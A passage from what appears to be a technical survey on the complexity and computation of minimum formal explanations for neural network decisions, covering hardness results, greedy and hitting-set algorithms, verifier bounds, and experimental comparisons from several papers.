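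Let N be the total number of features. For any ε above zero, making m a large enough power of n shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an explanation within a factor of N^(1 − ε) of the smallest, unless P = NP. Keeping every feature already guarantees a factor of N, so under the same assumption no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur state the same limit for a single baseline, but their proof has a gap. They start from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. The size of this clique is very hard to approximate. In their construction, however, the smallest explanation consists of the points outside the largest clique. If the graph has 1,000 points and its largest clique has ten, the smallest explanation has 990 features, and keeping all 1,000 is only about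 1% too long. For any graph, a simple method finds an explanation at most twice as long as the smallest. Whenever two unconnected points are both outside the explanation, the method adds both. Any explanation must contain at least one of them, so at least half of the added points are needed. The construction with added features proves their claim without cliques.

The claim in *Unifying Formal Explanations* is correct as stated for contrastive sets. Let the network compute only φ, so that the all-ones input has class 0. Moving a set of features to the baseline changes the class only if the resulting assignment makes φ true. If no assignment does, no contrastive set exists. A method that guarantees any approximation factor, however large, must return a valid set whenever one exists, so it would decide whether φ can be true. No polynomial-time method can do this unless P = NP.

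### Models for which the greedy choice is exact

Greedy methods can find the minimum when each feature contributes to the output independently of the others. Take a perceptron that outputs class 1 if

5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 6

When the input is all ones, the sum is 11. In the worst case, a freed feature drops to 0, so a set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 6.

| Fixed features | Lowest possible sum | Sufficient? |
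|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | No |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 6 | Yes |

Fixing the features with the largest weights first gives {1,2}. This is a minimum explanation because no set of features has a larger total weight than the same number of features with the largest weights. If the largest weight is less than 6, no single feature can reach 6. The same reasoning applies to any number of features and any threshold.

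Deletion also finds {1,2} if it tries to free the features with the smallest weights first. If it starts with x₁, it can free that feature because the other three weights add up to exactly 6, but it then has to keep all three of those features. Greedy deletion can therefore miss the smallest explanation even when the problem is easy. It needs the right order, which for a perceptron can be read directly from the weights.

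Weights can be negative and features can be 0, so Barceló and colleagues rank features by how much they support the current class. A feature with value 0 and weight −5 scores 5, because changing it to 1 would lower the sum by 5. A feature with value 1 and weight −2 scores −2, because changing it to 0 would raise the sum by 2.

This easy case covers only exact rules. In the example, fixing x₁ alone keeps the class for seven of the eight combinations of the other features. For perceptrons with many features, Barceló and colleagues prove that exactly counting the combinations that keep the class is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A polynomial-time algorithm can still estimate the count well.

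### Neural additive models

A neural additive model replaces each weight with a small network that takes a single feature as input. The model adds the outputs of these networks to a constant and predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same greedy idea finds minimum explanations for these models.

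The relevant number is a feature's possible drop, or how far its output can fall when the feature varies within its limits. In the following example, with a constant of −3, the current total is 5.

| Feature | Current output | Lowest possible output | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With all features free, the total can fall by 8.5, which would change the class. Fixing feature 2 limits the fall to 3.5, so {2} is a minimum explanation. Feature 1 contributes most to the prediction, but fixing it isn't enough, because the total could still fall by 5.5.

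To rank the features, the algorithm has to find the lowest output of each small network, which can itself be hard to compute exactly. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, compute an interval that contains the lowest output.
2. Ask a verifier whether the output always stays above the middle of the interval, and keep the half that the answer points to. The algorithm does this for all features in parallel.
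3. Stop when the intervals for the possible drops no longer overlap, and sort the features by their drops.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked features that is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues prove that a sufficient set remains sufficient if one of its features is swapped for a feature outside the set with a larger drop. Some minimum explanation must therefore consist of the features with the largest drops. Finding how many of these features are needed takes only about log₂ n queries about the whole model, or about five for 20 features, while deletion needs 20. Ranking the features takes additional queries, but each concerns only one small network. The closer two drops are, the more of these queries it takes to tell which is larger.

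In their experiments, Bassan and colleagues obtained smaller explanations in less time than with earlier algorithms, although those only aim for subset-minimal ones.

The guarantee disappears once the small networks read two features each. Take a graph with one feature per point, and let the model add up

1 − ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v)

for every line between two points u and v. For features of 0 and 1, each term is 1 if at least one end of the line has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the model predict class 1 only if every term is 1. At the input of all ones, a set of features is then sufficient exactly when it contains at least one end of every line. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. Allowing features to interact in pairs is therefore enough to make the minimum hard to find, even though a factor of two is still easy to guarantee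 in this example.

### Which results survive the refuted hypothesis

Some hardness results assume more than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow discusses the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

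The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. An algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps would also have refuted the hypothesis, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method finds the smallest explanation for every network or tree | P ≠ NP | Stands |
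| No method finds it for every network with polynomially many queries to a perfect verifier | An NP oracle does not make all of Σ₂ᵖ solvable in polynomial time | Stands |
| No fast method guarantees a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) for exact reasons, or n^(1 − ε) with exceptions or one baseline | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Some lower bounds on learning small decision trees | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost its support |

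When the hypothesis behind a hardness proof is refuted, the problem may still be hard, but the proof no longer shows it. In some cases, another proof exists that relies on a weaker assumption. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) concerns a learner that can ask for a function's output on any input and must describe the function with a small tree. TREPAN faces the same task when it queries a network. The paper proves NP-hardness, so its result does not depend on the refuted hypothesis.

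## Searching for the true minimum

A method that is slow in the worst case can still finish on a particular network and input, despite the hardness theorems. Researchers search for a smallest sufficient reason using contrastive sets, which restrict what an explanation can leave out.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

A set C of features is a contrastive set for the decision f(x) if changing only these features can change the class:

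∃z: f(z_C; x_rest) ≠ f(x)

For x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂) at (1,1,1), {1,3} is a contrastive set because changing x₁ and x₃ gives (0,1,0), which has class 0. The set {2,3} is also contrastive because changing x₂ and x₃ gives (1,0,0), which has class 0. Both are subset-minimal because changing any single input leaves the class at 1.

A sufficient reason S must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Otherwise, some contrastive set would lie entirely outside S, and changing its features could change the class while S stayed fixed. Conversely, any set S that contains at least one feature from every contrastive set is sufficient. If it were not, it would have an exception, and the features in which that exception differs from x would form a contrastive set outside S.

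A hitting set of a list of sets shares at least one element with every set on the list. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and a minimum explanation is a smallest hitting set. In the example, {3} and {1,2} both hit {1,3} and {2,3}, but {1,2} is twice as large.

This relationship, known as hitting-set duality, works in both directions. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which {2,3} is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. Either feature alone hits this set, so the subset-minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {3}.

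Finding a smallest hitting set is the set cover problem again, where each feature covers the contrastive sets that contain it. Over a whole domain, however, there can be far too many contrastive sets to list.

### Collecting contrastive sets as needed

Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the full list with an algorithm that asks the verifier for one contrastive set at a time:

1. Start with an empty list of contrastive sets.
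2. Find a smallest set h of features that hits every set on the list.
3. Ask the verifier whether h is a sufficient reason. If it proves that h is, return h.
4. Otherwise, take the verifier's counterexample, add the set of features in which it differs from x to the list, and go back to step 2.

The table follows the algorithm for the three-feature function at (1,1,1).

| Contrastive sets on the list | Proposal h | Verifier's answer | Set added |
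|---|---|---|---|
| None | No features | Counterexample (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| {1,2,3} | {1} | Counterexample (1,0,0) | {2,3} |
| {1,2,3}, {2,3} | {2} | Counterexample (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| {1,2,3}, {2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | Proof | |

In the third row, {3} would also have hit both sets, and choosing it would have saved a query.

The first proposal that passes is a minimum explanation. Every sufficient reason hits all contrastive sets, including those on the list, so it has at least as many features as the smallest hitting set of the list. The size of every failed proposal is therefore a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation, even if the search stops early.

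The algorithm cannot propose the same set twice, because each counterexample adds a contrastive set that the failed proposal does not hit. It therefore ends after finitely many queries if the verifier settles each one. A timeout is a bigger problem here than in deletion, because it gives the exact search neither a proof nor a new contrastive set.

### Why the number of queries varies so much

The choice of counterexamples strongly affects how long the search takes. Take the function x₁₀₁ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₁₀₀) at the input of all ones, where {101} is the minimum explanation. If every counterexample changes all the free features, each may exclude only one wrong proposal, and the algorithm might try the empty set and then {1} through {100} before reaching {101} on the 102nd query. With counterexamples that change as few features as possible, the first two contrastive sets might be {1,101} and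 {2,101}. Only feature 101 is in both, so three queries are enough.

Small contrastive sets don't always help the exact search. Suppose the class is the majority value of 21 binary features, and all of them are 1. Any 11 features are a minimum explanation, and deletion finds one with 21 queries. The exact search must also prove that no smaller explanation exists, and nearly all its work goes into ruling out the 352,716 sets of ten features. Each set needs its own counterexample, because changing the class requires changing at least 11 features, and a set of ten leaves exactly 11 free. Only the contrastive set made of those 11 can exclude it.

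Bassan and Katz also note that finding a smallest hitting set gets harder as the list grows, although solvers often manage it in practice.

### Early measurements on small networks

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the exact search with deletion on 12 datasets of 9 to 32 features, using networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. They allowed 30 minutes per dataset to explain every sample. Deletion finished on all 12 datasets, and the exact search finished on nine. The table gives the averages per explanation for those nine, with the faster of their two solvers.

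| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Size, minimum | Seconds, deletion | Seconds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| Spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
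| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Minimum explanations were on average 2% to 24% shorter than subset-minimal ones and took about 2 to 48 times as long to find. The largest reduction was about two features, on the hepatitis data. Ignatiev and colleagues considered the overall advantage of minimum explanations questionable, since subset-minimal ones were usually only slightly larger.

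The comparison leaves out the three datasets on which the exact search timed out, and the gap could be wider there. It also provides little evidence about images. On MNIST digits, the exact search did not find a single minimum explanation within an hour, while deletion took about 53 seconds per explanation.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) searches for minimum explanations of networks that judge whether a text of up to 100 words is positive or negative. The networks represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar words close together. An explanation fixes some words, and each of the others can move within a box around its nearest neighbours. Without such a limit, the explanation would usually be the entire text.

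The exact search often had trouble finishing when the boxes were large. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added attacks that try to change the class by altering as few words as possible. These attacks produce small contrastive sets in batches, which reduces the number of verification queries. Their second algorithm uses branch-and-bound to search for the largest set of words that can safely vary, adding one word at a time and ruling out words that cannot belong to the set.

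They also tested rules from Anchors on the same networks. For one type of network, the rules averaged a precision of 0.996 on film reviews and 0.975 on tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of them were sufficient when the other words could vary within the boxes. For convolutional networks, 0% and 5.4% were sufficient. Anchors does not guarantee this kind of robustness. The exact search can repair such a rule by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make it sufficient.

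The search can also test for bias. For example, if every sufficient reason includes the name of an actor or director, then by duality the names form a contrastive set, so changing only the names can change the prediction.

### Recent exact searches

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses hitting sets to look for the smallest circuit in an image classifier. A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Its elements are neurons or filters instead of input features, and the counterpart of a contrastive set is a set of elements of which every circuit must include at least one.

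Hadad and colleagues test all sets of up to three elements for this property, skipping those that contain a set already found, and then compute a smallest hitting set. No circuit can be smaller than this hitting set. In some runs, greedy deletion had found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that the circuit was minimum. In others, the hitting set itself passed verification, so it was a minimum circuit. The method was the slowest of the three they compared.

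The hitting-set method requires monotonicity, meaning that adding elements to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Monotonicity fails, for example, in an artificial network with six elements that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first element alone gives the right answer for every input, and the other five cancel out. Removing only the second element breaks this cancellation and makes the output wrong. The method would therefore imply that every circuit must contain the second element, even though the first alone is a valid circuit. Rules with exceptions cause the same problem.

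For simpler models, the exact search can be fast. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies linear models that add up weighted features and decline to answer if the total lies between two thresholds. When the model gives a class, only one threshold matters, and a greedy algorithm provably finds a minimum explanation, as it does for perceptrons.

When the model declines, the explanation must guarantee that the total stays between the two thresholds. Suppose the total can rise or fall by at most 4.

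| Feature | Possible rise | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Fixing feature 3 is enough, because the others can then change the total by at most 4 in either direction. A method that first fixes the feature that can raise the total most would choose feature 1 and then need to fix a second feature to limit how far the total can fall.

Fernandes and Rocha solve these cases with integer programming, using one yes-or-no variable per feature. The problem is NP-hard in general, but on ten datasets, including MNIST, their method was faster than an earlier one that guarantees only subset-minimal explanations. It also gave shorter explanations, especially when the model abstained. It can be this fast partly because checking a set of features requires only two sums.

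Neural additive models lie between these two cases. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimum explanation of such a model takes a number of queries to an NP oracle that is at most proportional to the model's size.

### Does GreedyRuleCF find the shortest rule?

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, apply the duality to rules with inequalities, such as "if income is at most 500, then the loan is refused". They call an input that gets the opposite decision a counterfactual. For each counterfactual, an exact rule must contain at least one condition that the counterfactual violates.

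Their algorithm GreedyRuleCF keeps a list of candidate rules, sorted by length:

1. Take the shortest candidate and ask a separate program, GeCo, for counterfactuals that meet all its conditions.
2. If GeCo finds none, return the candidate.
3. Otherwise, find every subset-minimal set of new conditions that together exclude these counterfactuals. Add each such set to the candidate to make a new, longer candidate.
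4. Keep only the q shortest candidates and go back to step 1.

In one of their examples, the bank refuses a loan to a customer aged 50 with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The current candidate is "age at most 50 and at least four accounts". GeCo finds two customers who meet these conditions but would get the loan. One has five accounts and an income of 900, and the other has an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. The single condition "income at most 500" excludes both, as does the pair "at most four accounts" and "debt at least 10,000". The algorithm therefore continues with two candidates, one with three conditions and one with four.

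Despite its name, GreedyRuleCF can return to a different candidate if an earlier choice turns out badly. It finds a shortest exact rule under three conditions:

- step 3 generates every subset-minimal set of new conditions
- step 4 never discards a candidate that could still grow into a shortest rule
- GeCo finds a counterfactual whenever one exists

To see why, let M be a shortest exact rule. The search starts from the empty rule, which is part of M. Whenever the algorithm extends a candidate that is part of M, the remaining conditions of M exclude all the new counterfactuals. Some subset-minimal selection of these conditions also excludes them, so one of the new candidates is again part of M. The list therefore always contains a candidate no longer than M. Since the algorithm takes the shortest candidate first, it cannot return a rule longer than M.

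The three-feature function shows how the limit q can invalidate this argument. Suppose the first counterfactual at (1,1,1) is (0,1,0), which gives the candidates "x₁ = 1" and "x₃ = 1". With q = 1, the algorithm may keep only "x₁ = 1" and end with two conditions. With q = 2, it keeps both candidates and finds that "x₃ = 1" is enough. Geng and colleagues set q to 50 for most datasets and 20 for the largest.

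GeCo searches for counterfactuals by random trial, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. If it misses one, the algorithm may return a false rule, which is worse than a rule that is too long. Geng and colleagues tested GreedyRuleCF on decision trees for two datasets, with 10,000 decisions each, and all its rules were exact and as short as possible. For networks, they found exceptions to 1% of the rules on credit data from FICO and 23% of those on Yelp reviews.

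These tests also used GeCo, so even the rules that passed are unproven. The strongest evidence comes from 1,000 artificial classifiers, each consisting of a single known rule with two to eight conditions. GreedyRuleCF recovered the rule every time.

Geng and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm that combines and alters rules at random. Its rules were often one or two conditions longer than the minimum, but it called GeCo less often than GreedyRuleCF did. On the Yelp data, GreedyRuleCF made about 35 times as many calls, each taking about two seconds.

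### Fixing the length and maximizing the fit

One can also reverse the problem by fixing the length of a description and searching for the best fit. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) do this for single neurons in image classifiers. They use formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white" to describe the parts of images that activate a neuron most strongly. Each pixel in their datasets has labels for the concepts it shows, such as an object, a material or a colour.

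They measure fit by intersection over union (IoU). If N is the set of pixels where the neuron is active and L is the set of pixels that match the description, then

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical, and an IoU of 0 means they share no pixels. Unlike fidelity, IoU does not count pixels outside both sets as agreement.

The formulas have at most three concepts, joined one at a time by OR, AND or AND NOT. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion possible formulas. At 0.005 seconds each, testing them all would take more than two years per neuron. Earlier methods used beam search, usually with a small beam, so they could miss the best formula.

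La Rosa and Gilpin instead calculate the highest and lowest IoU that each unfinished formula could still reach. For pixels with only one label, they can work out exactly how joining two concepts changes the match, but for pixels with several labels, they calculate limits. For example, if an image has 50 such pixels where the neuron is active, and concept A covers 30 of them and concept B covers 25, then "A OR B" covers between 30 and 50.

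| Formula | Fewest active pixels covered | Most active pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 30 | 50 |
| A AND B | 5 | 25 |
| A AND NOT B | 5 | 25 |

The same reasoning limits the number of pixels that match a formula but do not activate the neuron. The highest possible IoU is the largest possible overlap divided by the sum of the number of active pixels and the smallest possible number of these extra pixels. If more concepts can still be added to the formula, the calculation allows for the most they could add.

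For example, suppose a neuron is active at 1,000 pixels. If an unfinished formula can cover at most 60 of these and must include at least 200 pixels where the neuron is inactive, its IoU cannot exceed 60/1,200 = 0.05. If another formula is guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.07, the algorithm can discard the unfinished formula and every formula built from it.

The algorithm always continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit on its IoU. It first computes quick limits from totals for the whole dataset, then calculates tighter limits image by image for the most promising formulas. Since the upper limit is never below a formula's true IoU, the algorithm cannot discard the best formula.

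The table gives the average time per neuron for 50 neurons of ResNet18, an image classifier. All the beam searches had a width of 5.

| Dataset | Concepts | Overlapping labels | Exact search | Ordinary beam search | Fastest beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | No | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K | 847 | No | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198 | Often | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 102 s |

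On Broden, the exact search took about 1.6 hours per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search but over 50 times as long as the fastest version. Overlapping labels make the limits looser, so the algorithm can discard fewer formulas.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the exact results on Broden with beam search results for three networks. They report that about 10% to 40% of the beam-search descriptions were suboptimal. These percentages include formulas that reach the same IoU but connect the concepts differently. The third column excludes those formulas, and the last two columns give average IoUs for the neurons whose descriptions differed.

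| Network | Description differs | Beam search has lower IoU | IoU, beam search | IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Where exact search and beam search gave different descriptions, exact search raised the average IoU by only about 5% to 7%. Even the best formulas fit these neurons poorly, with an overlap of less than 8% of the combined area. The limits on length and vocabulary reduced the fit for these neurons far more than beam search did.

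A small difference in IoU can change what a reader concludes about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040, which does not require the sinks to be white.

Two formulas with the same IoU can also suggest different things about a neuron. Beam search described another neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader might conclude that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such images. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, and the dataset does contain images of flowers in dining rooms.

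The search time grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The search also takes longer for neurons that match no concept well, because many formulas have similar scores and the algorithm can discard few of them. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search first and reserving the exact search for neurons with an IoU of at least 0.04.

The guarantee covers only formulas that the algorithm can build by adding one concept at a time. The algorithm cannot build "Table AND NOT (white AND wood)" this way, even though that formula has only three concepts, so a better description of this form could exist.

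## What can be guaranteed without proof of minimality

An exact search that runs out of time still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. Deletion can supply a sufficient reason, though it may be longer than the smallest one. The table ranks the guarantees a method can prove for exact rules, from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | Evidence that earns it | What may still be wrong |
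|---|---|---|
| Minimum | A proof of sufficiency, and a lower bound equal to the explanation's size | Nothing, as far as length is concerned |
| Within a proved factor of the minimum | A proof of sufficiency, and a smaller lower bound | The explanation may be too long by up to that factor |
| Subset-minimal | A proof of sufficiency, and a counterexample for each feature kept | A much shorter explanation may exist |
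| Minimal relative to one verifier | A proof of sufficiency, and a failed attempt to free each feature kept | Some features may also be superfluous |
| Sufficient only | A proof of sufficiency | Most features may be superfluous |
| Sufficient on samples | No exception among the inputs tested | The rule may be false |

A proved approximation factor ranks above subset-minimality because it limits the explanation's length relative to the minimum, but neither guarantee implies the other. For x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂) at (1,1,1), the set {1,3} is within a factor of two of the minimum even though feature 1 is unnecessary. For x₁₀₁ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₁₀₀) with every feature equal to 1, the first 100 features are subset-minimal, but feature 101 alone is enough. A large factor guarantees little, since the set of all n features is always within a factor of n of the minimum.

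A model's structure can replace the lower bound, as it does for perceptrons and neural additive models. Refaeli and colleagues extend such guarantees to additive models whose small networks each read several features. If the interactions between features have a suitable structure, the number of verification queries grows linearly instead of exponentially. They consider it unlikely that the guarantees can be extended efficiently to neural networks in general.

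All the guarantees except the last also depend on the verifier. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues point out that even complete verifiers, which in principle settle every query, often have numerical tolerances and time limits.

Rules with exceptions have fewer guarantees. The approximation factors for growing an explanation apply only to global explanations. For single decisions, Bassan and colleagues show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that even finding a subset-minimal explanation can be NP-hard. The logarithmic bound on greedy selection is proved for rule sets, but it compares the result only with other selections from the same candidate rules.

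### An upper and a lower bound

Any sufficient reason gives an upper bound on the smallest size. Contrastive sets give a lower bound, because every sufficient reason contains at least one feature from each of them. If there are five contrastive sets and no two share a feature, every sufficient reason needs at least five features. A sufficient reason with seven features is then at most 7/5 = 1.4 times as large as the smallest one, even if the smallest size is unknown.

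Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal Approximated Minimal Explanations of Neural Networks*, compute both bounds in parallel. Bassan and Katz presented the method at a verification conference in April 2023, under the title *Towards Formal XAI*. One process shortens the explanation by deletion, and its current size is the upper bound. The other is the search for single features and pairs that also lets deletion skip queries. It computes the lower bound as follows:

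1. Test each feature alone, and add 1 to the lower bound for each one that can change the class.
2. Test all pairs of the remaining features, to find those that can change the class together.
3. Find the smallest set of features that contains at least one member of each such pair, and add its size to the lower bound.

These queries are fairly easy because all but one or two features stay fixed, but there are many of them. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, so the method stops at pairs. Stopping there can make the lower bound very weak. In the earlier majority example with 21 features, the class changes only if at least 11 features change, so the method finds no contrastive pairs and cannot show that an explanation with 11 features is the smallest possible.

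Bassan and Katz tested the method on two networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. One classifies MNIST digits and the other classifies clothing from Fashion-MNIST. After an hour, the upper bound was on average 1.61 times the lower bound for MNIST and 1.19 times for Fashion-MNIST. (The paper's appendix gives 1.23 for the second figure.) Only 16% of the MNIST runs finished within the hour, so more time might have improved the MNIST ratio.

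The ratios come from the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident. Changing a single pixel is more likely to change the class of such an image, which raises the lower bound, so the ratios could be worse for ordinary images.

### Why the reported factors may be too low

Step 3 is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. For the experiments, Bassan and Katz used a greedy algorithm that repeatedly takes any pair with no chosen member and adds both of its members to the set, until no such pair remains. The resulting set can be up to twice as large as the smallest cover, so its size is not a valid lower bound.

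For the three-feature function at (1,1,1), the contrastive pairs are {1,3} and {2,3}. The greedy algorithm takes the first pair and adds features 1 and 3, which also covers the second pair. The resulting set has two features, but the minimum explanation, {3}, has one. If deletion had returned {1,2}, both bounds would be 2, and the method would wrongly certify {1,2} as minimum.

Half the size of the greedy set is a valid lower bound on the size of any sufficient reason. The algorithm picks pairs that share no features, so every sufficient reason needs a separate feature for each pair. In the example, the algorithm picks one pair, which gives the correct bound of 1.

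Bassan and Katz do not mention halving the size of the greedy set. If they used its full size, some of their factors are too low. Suppose a lower bound of five comes from one feature that can change the class alone and a greedy set of four. Halving the four gives a valid bound of 1 + 2 = 3, and the factor for a seven-feature explanation rises from 1.4 to 2.33. The reported averages could at most double, to 3.22 for MNIST and 2.38 for Fashion-MNIST. The increase is probably smaller, because features that can change the class alone count in full, and the method found many of these early in the MNIST runs.

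A factor also depends on which explanations one compares. Bassan and Katz repeated the experiment with groups of neighbouring pixels, so that an explanation fixes or frees each group as a whole. The caveat about the lower bound applies to these results too.

| Dataset | Units | Runs finished in an hour | Average seconds | Factor, compared with explanations made of groups | Factor, compared with explanations made of pixels |
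|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | – | 1.61 |
| MNIST | Groups | 100% | 115.3 | 1.49 | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 100% | 140.8 | – | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Groups | 100% | 119.6 | 1.15 | 1.62 |

Grouping pixels made the MNIST runs about 28 times faster, and the explanations were close to the shortest that can be built from whole groups. But an explanation made of single pixels might be only a fifth as long.

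### When the verifier cannot decide

The variant of deletion by De Palma and colleagues, which leaves undecided features free in later queries, is part of a program called FaVeX. It sorts the features into three groups:

- invariant features, which the verifier has proved safe to free
- counterfactual features, for which the verifier found a counterexample
- unknown features, for which the verifier timed out

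The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features.

The table gives the full results for their breast tumour example, in which each of the nine features may change by at most 0.6.

| Feature | Plain deletion | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Freed after a proof | Invariant |
| 6 | Kept after a counterexample | Counterfactual |
| 7 | Kept after a timeout | Unknown |
| 8 | Freed after a proof | Counterfactual |
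| 9 | Kept after a timeout | Counterfactual |

Letting feature 7 vary also leads to a counterexample for feature 9, but the explanation grows from {6,7,9} to {6,7,8,9}. Since plain deletion proved that {6,7,9} is sufficient, feature 8 is unnecessary and the longer explanation is not subset-minimal.

It isn't minimal relative to the verifier either. De Palma and colleagues call an explanation verifier-optimal if it meets three conditions:

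1. The verifier proves that the class stays the same when only the invariant features vary, but cannot prove this when any one further feature varies too.
2. The verifier reaches no decision when the invariant and unknown features vary.
3. The verifier finds a counterexample when any one counterfactual feature varies along with the invariant and unknown ones.

The FaVeX result in the example fails the first condition, because the verifier proved during plain deletion that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together. The paper still states as a theorem that FaVeX always returns a verifier-optimal explanation. Its proof does not account for the fact that FaVeX tests every feature while the unknown ones also vary, which makes it harder for the verifier to prove invariance. A final pass could fix this by testing each remaining feature while only that feature and the invariant ones vary. In the example,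 this pass would remove feature 8.

After its first timeout, FaVeX can hardly free any more features. To free one, the verifier would have to prove that the class stays the same when that feature and all the unknown ones change, and it has already failed to prove this for the unknown ones alone. FaVeX therefore needs an order that puts most of the removable features first. In the experiments on large networks, its explanations were at most 3% longer than those from plain deletion. The table adds three cases to the MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs discussed earlier. The averages cover ten images for the smaller networks and three for the largest.

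| Data | ReLUs | Pixels, plain deletion | Minutes | Pixels, FaVeX | Of these, counterfactual | Of these, unknown | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | 247.8 | 45 | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 461.0 | 150 | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 730.7 | 425 | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 109 |

As on that MNIST network, plain deletion found no counterexamples in any of these cases. FaVeX found counterexamples for 45% to 64% of the pixels it kept and took much less time.

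Whether a pixel counts as counterfactual or unknown depends partly on the search. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, De Palma and colleagues tried three orders that led to explanations of almost the same size, between 729 and 736 pixels, but the number of counterfactual pixels ranged from 467 to 522. On the largest MNIST network, a plain sequential search found counterexamples for 142 pixels, while FaVeX, which starts each search from the result of the previous one, found them for 207. An unknown pixel may therefore be as important as a counterfactual one.

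### Freeing many features at once

Features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, as with x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1). A yes or no answer for each feature alone is therefore not enough to justify freeing several at once.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, also uses the numbers behind these answers. Bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far each rival class can get ahead of the predicted class. This limit is a weighted sum of the features, so one can calculate how much each feature could add to it. If the limit for rival i is −Bᵢ at the original input, and changing feature j can raise it by at most cᵢⱼ, then a set A of features can safely vary together if

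∑ cᵢⱼ < Bᵢ for every rival i

where the sum runs over all features j in A. Boumazouza and colleagues call this test a batch certificate. One can think of Bᵢ as a budget and of cᵢⱼ as the cost of freeing feature j. Freeing as many features as possible is then a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a limit.

With two classes there is only one budget, and it is optimal to free the features that use the least of it first. With more classes, each feature uses part of a separate budget for each rival class, and the problem is NP-hard. FAME then uses a greedy step. For each feature, it calculates the largest share of any budget that freeing the feature would use, then frees the feature with the smallest such share. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this step with two rival classes.

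| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

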